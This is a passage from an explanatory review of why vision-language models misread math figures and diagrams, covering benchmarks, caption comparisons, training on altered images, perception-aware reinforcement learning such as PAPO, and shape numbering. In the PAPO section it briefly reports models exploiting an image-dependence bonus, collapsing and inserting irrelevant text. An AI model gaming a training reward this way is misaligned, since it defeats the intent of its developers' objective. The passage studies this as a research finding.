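The network had 77 edges and 68 nodes, so it had 77 − 68 + 1 = 10 regions. The agent's program confused some of the lines with cracks between the stones and found only 67 edges and 56 nodes, so the agent answered 12. In another case, a program mistook a shadowed hedge in a maze for a path, and the agent accepted the route even though its own picture showed the mistake.

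Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with poor perception can't detect when its code has failed. Their examples fit this, but there are only four, and they were chosen to illustrate it. The agents were also slow, taking 12 to 15 minutes per question, and each question cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

### What remained weak in November 2026

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that have since succeeded GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The benchmark has 2,876 questions about images, sorted into 21 abilities. The team accepted a question only if three people answered it correctly within a minute. A model gets credit for a question if any of its three attempts is right.

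| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Qwen3.8-Max (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 10.7 |
| Reading text content | 137 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Recognising characters | 484 | 53.9 | 66.9 | 19.6 |
| Orientation and viewpoint | 108 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 23.1 |
| Following contours | 61 | 68.9 | 54.1 | 24.6 |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 55.8 |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 28.0 |
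| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 61.9 |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 37.2 |

*Selected scores from Su and colleagues.*

The scoring rule makes the models look more accurate than they are. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy on a single attempt at the counting questions is somewhere between 9% and 27.5%. On the other hand, the team lowered the scores by removing questions that models found easy, and it didn't specify which models it used or how strict the filter was. The scores therefore show what these models still find difficult but not how often they misread ordinary images.

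Some of the questions are also difficult. One requires counting the rings of a certain colour, of which there are 106. GPT-6 Astra failed in all three attempts, answering 56, 78 and 121. But a person would need great care to count 106 rings in a minute, and few mathematics problems require anything like it.

In another example, closer to the misreading of a label, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. A model that corrects an unusual word might also replace an unusual value in a diagram with a more typical one. Su and colleagues present the case as an illustration and don't measure how common such errors are.

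Ordinary diagrams are usually much easier to read than the images in ActiveVision. The triangle problem's three facts fit into one sentence, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images that no sentence could describe. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of the ActiveVision puzzles and, in Kimi's tests, 94.8% of the competition problems in MATH-Vision. Most of the MATH-Vision problems can evidently be solved without tracing a tangled path.

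The same weaknesses matter more when a figure contains several crossing curves, a circuit or a network of nodes. GPT-4o was especially inconsistent on DynaMath's graph theory problems, where a solver has to follow the links. A model may also have to count unlabelled gridlines on an axis, and if it skips one, it can get the period of a sine wave wrong even though it recognises the curve and knows how to find its period.

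## Changing the training or adding tools

Changing a model's training or giving it a tool can test an explanation of why it fails. If it fails because it overlooks details in the figure, training it to use the figure or giving it a tool to enlarge the figure should make it fail less often. The test needs a good control, because extra training or a longer answer can raise accuracy for other reasons. If the fault is inconsistency, the test also needs variants of each problem, since average accuracy can rise while worst-case accuracy falls, as happened to GPT-4o on DynaMath when the prompt included worked examples.

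### Captions for a text-only model

In *Vision Matters*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared language models given captions of the figures with vision-language models given the figures themselves. A Qwen vision-language model wrote the captions.

| Model | Input | MATH-Vision (%) | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) | We-Math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | question only | 24.3 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
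| Qwen2.5-7B | question and caption | 28.5 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | question and figure | 25.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | question only | 37.7 | 30.7 | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| QwQ-32B | question and caption | 42.7 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 63.3 |
| QVQ-72B | question and figure | 35.6 | 69.2 | 52.8 | 65.3 |

*Scores from Li and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ-32B are language models that can't take images.*

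The language models with captions did better than the vision-language models in three of the eight comparisons. A caption contains less information than the image, so Li and colleagues argue that a vision-language model with equally good language skills should never do worse than a language model with captions. When it does do worse, they infer that it can describe the figure but fails to use the description in its reasoning.

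The models' language skills may not be equal, though. On MATH-Vision, QwQ-32B beat QVQ-72B even without captions, so it was probably better at these problems. The smaller pair is stronger evidence, because the captions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. They raised the language model's MATH-Vision score by 4.2 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the figures scored only 1.1 points more than the language model did with no visual information. On MathVista, however, the vision-language models were about eight to nine points ahead, so the captions must have left out much of what those figures showed.

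### Training on altered images

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images that they had altered in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- placing an unrelated image beside the figure
- blending the figure with a faint unrelated image, with the figure weighted at 80% to 95%
- rotating the figure slightly, for example by up to 15 degrees

None of these alterations changes the answer. The team used five training sets and three methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and preference training, in which a model learns to favour a correct solution over an incorrect one. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained one model with the alterations and one without.

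Average accuracy on the four benchmarks rose in all 15 cases, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, with a mean gain of about 0.9. These figures correct one reported average that doesn't match its four scores. The paper gives the mean gain as approximately two percentage points, which fits the relative gains better than the absolute ones. Chance could explain any single gain of this size, but probably not 15 in the same direction, even though the comparisons share a starting model and test questions and so aren't independent.

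It is less clear why the alterations helped. With reinforcement learning on GeoQA, the average was 53.3% without alterations and 54.4% with all three. Used alone, placing unrelated images alongside the figures gave 54.1%, blending gave 53.6%, and rotation made no difference. As a control, the team tried changes meant to destroy information. Heavy blurring and cropping lowered the score to 52.3%, but heavy noise raised it to 53.9%, more than blending or rotation did. If the model had improved by learning to pick out the relevant part of the figure, noise shouldn't have helped as much. Perhaps the noise left the figures legible, or perhaps any variety in the training images helps a little.

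Li and colleagues also trained three stronger models further with altered images, and the models' scores rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points. They compared these scores with the models' scores before the extra training, so the gain could have come from training longer rather than from the altered images.

These scores are averages on fixed benchmarks. Testing on the altered drawings in MathLens would show whether the training also made answers more consistent. Two kinds of those drawings closely resemble the alterations discussed above.

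### Rewarding dependence on the image

Reinforcement learning on final answers gives a model no direct reason to use the figure. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

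If two of five attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 ≈ 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training makes the tokens of right attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a label read from the figure or the word "therefore".

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors of a small model trained this way and attributed 67% of them to perception. They then added a reward for depending on the image. For a question q, an image I and a response o, their method (PAPO) maximises

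J = J_GRPO + γ · D[π(o | q, I) ‖ π(o | q, I_mask)] − η₁ · H[π] − η₂ · H[π_mask]

J_GRPO is the usual objective, and π(o | q, I) is the probability the model gives to the response. I_mask is the image with about 60% of its patches blacked out. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities change when those patches are masked. H is the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, computed with and without the mask. The weights γ, η₁ and η₂ set how much each term counts.

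In practice, the team estimates D from the ratio of the two probabilities:

r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_mask)

D ≈ r − log r − 1

In the triangle problem, suppose the model gives the token "45" a probability of 0.9 with the full figure and 0.3 with the masked one. Then r = 3 and D ≈ 3 − 1.1 − 1 = 0.9. A token that is equally likely with either figure has r = 1 and adds nothing.

A confident misreading would earn the same bonus. If the model reads the label as 35° with the same two probabilities, D is again 0.9, and only the reward for the final answer penalizes the error. Models can also exploit the bonus. When Wang and colleagues doubled γ to 0.04 for a 3-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, below the 47.9% it reached without the bonus. Models that collapsed in this way wrote irrelevant text in the middle of their solutions. The entropy terms are meant to prevent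 this collapse.

### How much of the gain comes from the image

Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%, but their control runs make the largest of these look much smaller.

| Size (parameters) | Training method | Without PAPO (%) | With PAPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 billion | GRPO without drift penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 | 3.0 |
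| 3 billion | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
| 7 billion | GRPO without drift penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 billion | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion | DAPO with entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 | 0.9 |

*Average scores of Qwen2.5-VL from Wang and colleagues. The drift penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without this penalty.*

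The 17.5% comes from the 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, whose training collapsed without PAPO. An entropy penalty alone, with no reward for using the image, recovered 7.3 of the 8.2 points. Removing the drift penalty from GRPO also helped the larger model almost as much as PAPO did.

Two comparisons isolate the effect of the image reward because their PAPO runs used no entropy terms. One is the first row of the table, and the other is a similar run with a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which gained 2.5 points. They are reasonable evidence that rewarding dependence on the image helps small models. For the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, more than half of the gain came from a single test of counting objects in generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Its other scores rose by an average of 1.3 points.

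Wang and colleagues also found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO training. Of 60 problems on which the GRPO model had made a perception error, the PAPO model solved 41%, repeated a perception error on 24%, and made another kind of error on 25%. Correcting a misreading therefore often isn't enough, because the model may then fail at a later step. But the evaluations ran at a temperature of 1, so the GRPO model might also have solved some of the 60 problems on a second attempt. They averaged eight runs per question, but they used fixed benchmarks and didn't report worst-case accuracy.

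### Later methods that treat tokens differently

PAPO applies its reward to every token, although few tokens depend strongly on the image, as *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) also found. In *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, Zhang and Liao (2026) instead single out suspicious tokens. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempt 100 problems 128 times each. In correct solutions, the model was more certain of a token the more that token depended on the image. In wrong solutions, it stayed uncertain even about tokens that depended strongly on the image, possibly because it had not extracted the necessary information from the figure.

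Their method uses the correct attempts at a problem to learn the normal combination of image dependence and uncertainty for each token. It then measures a token's distance M from that norm, roughly in standard deviations, and penalises distant tokens:

token advantage = Aᵢ + sigmoid(min(0, 3.03 − M)) − 0.5

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for an input of 0. A token with M below 3.03 therefore keeps the attempt's advantage, while a token with M = 5 has its advantage reduced by 0.38.

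Zhang and Liao tested the method on DynaMath, among other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% before training, 51.1% after ordinary GRPO and 56.6% with the token penalty. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores were 60.4%, 64.5% and 66.9%. The GRPO version of PAPO scored 52.8% in the same evaluation, though it was trained with five attempts per problem and the new method used 16.

These scores are averages, even though they come from a benchmark of variants. A gain of 5.5 points could mean that the model gets one more variant out of ten right on 55% of the seeds, but still doesn't get all ten right on any seed. Better use of the image may not have caused the gain, since the penalty also depends on uncertainty. Testing a penalty based on uncertainty alone would help separate the two effects.

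*PRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of inconsistency. It gives more weight to tokens that depend on the image, but only if their probabilities stay stable under slight noise that leaves the content unchanged. Without the stability condition, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 61.2%. This fits the idea that fragile readings cause some errors, but again the team didn't measure whether answers agreed across variants. The paper also reports a lead of almost 12 points over DAPO. However, on every benchmark its DAPO scores match those from Wang and colleagues' collapsed run, so the lead is weak evidence for the method.

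### Numbering the shapes

Marking the figure can help models without any extra training. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nanyang Technological University, Alibaba and the University of Macau, asked models to count shapes of one kind, such as isosceles triangles. The scenes had 19 shapes on average. The researchers drew each of 200 scenes four ways: plain, with a number above every shape, with shaded shapes, and with grid lines. The question and answer were the same for all four versions.

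Number labels raised the accuracy of all five models, by 6 to 17.5 points. In one plain scene, GPT-5.4 mini located shapes with phrases such as "on the left side" and counted an ellipse twice. With numbers, it listed the ellipses by label and got the right total. Numbers added 11.3 points on average, while shading added only 1.7 and grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1, so the benefit didn't come just from having more marks. Six versions of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 235 billion parameters, gained 9 to 23.5 points, so large models benefited too.

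Chen and colleagues conclude that models see the shapes but lose track of which ones they have counted. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the parts of the task. It gave the correct total number of shapes in 96.5% of the scenes and judged 95.9% of single, cropped shapes correctly, but counted the requested kind correctly in only 72.0% of the scenes.

Even with these figures, recognition errors alone could account for Claude's miscounts. If Claude judged each of 19 shapes with 95.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right in only 45% of scenes (0.959¹⁹ ≈ 0.45). When a scene contained the requested kind of shape, the cropped shape was always of that kind, so the test also reveals little about how often Claude counts look-alikes. Numbering recovered only six of the 28 points that Claude lost.

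Marks can also help a model read the figure more accurately. In another task, where models put clocks in order of time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was within five minutes on 82.5% of the clocks it reported when the dials had numerals, compared with 58.2% when they didn't. For angles, shading the region between the two lines reduced how often Gemini ranked an angle as if it had measured the wrong side, from 18.4% to 8.5%. A gain from marks therefore doesn't show whether a model had misread the figure or lost its place in it.

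The team also gave an agent running GPT-5.5 a script and instructions for adding such marks to street maps. The agent chose to mark 57 of 100 maps, and its overall score rose by about four points. On the 41 tasks where it numbered items, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 70.1%. With so few tasks, a gain this small is weak evidence that the marks help. The team reports only average accuracy for both experiments, although the shape scenes come in several versions, so a worst-case score could be calculated for them.

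### More inspection, same score

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) is a stricter test of models with tools. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues built its 161 tasks from images that life scientists interpret at work, such as gel blots, plasmid maps and microscope images. Models can run code and inspect processed copies of each image. Each model attempts every task three times, and a task counts as solved only if all three answers are right.

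In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% of the tasks (103) answered correctly in all three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 101. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved around three quarters of the tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved 63% every time and Kimi only 45%. Kimi's results changed between runs on about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra.

Models that inspected the images more didn't necessarily do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% versus 59%). This comparison is only correlational, and a model that sees well may need fewer checks. Artificial Analysis reports no runs without tools, so its results don't show how much tools help a given model. The ActiveVision experiment compared the same models with and without tools, and they did much better with them.

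In one task, the model must give the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, marked 22, on a gel. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and answered correctly.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 cropped the image, raised the contrast and measured the spot against the scale. It calculated about 48.7 kDa and also answered correctly.
- Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and drew grids and guide lines, but answered 50 to 70 kDa. It had apparently measured from the printed number 22, which sits slightly higher on the gel, at about 53 kDa.

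As with the ActiveVision agents, exact measurement doesn't help a model that measures the wrong object.

The three runs use identical images, so the score measures reliability on repeated questions, not on variants. A model that places spot 22 correctly three times might still fail if the label were moved to the other side of the spot.
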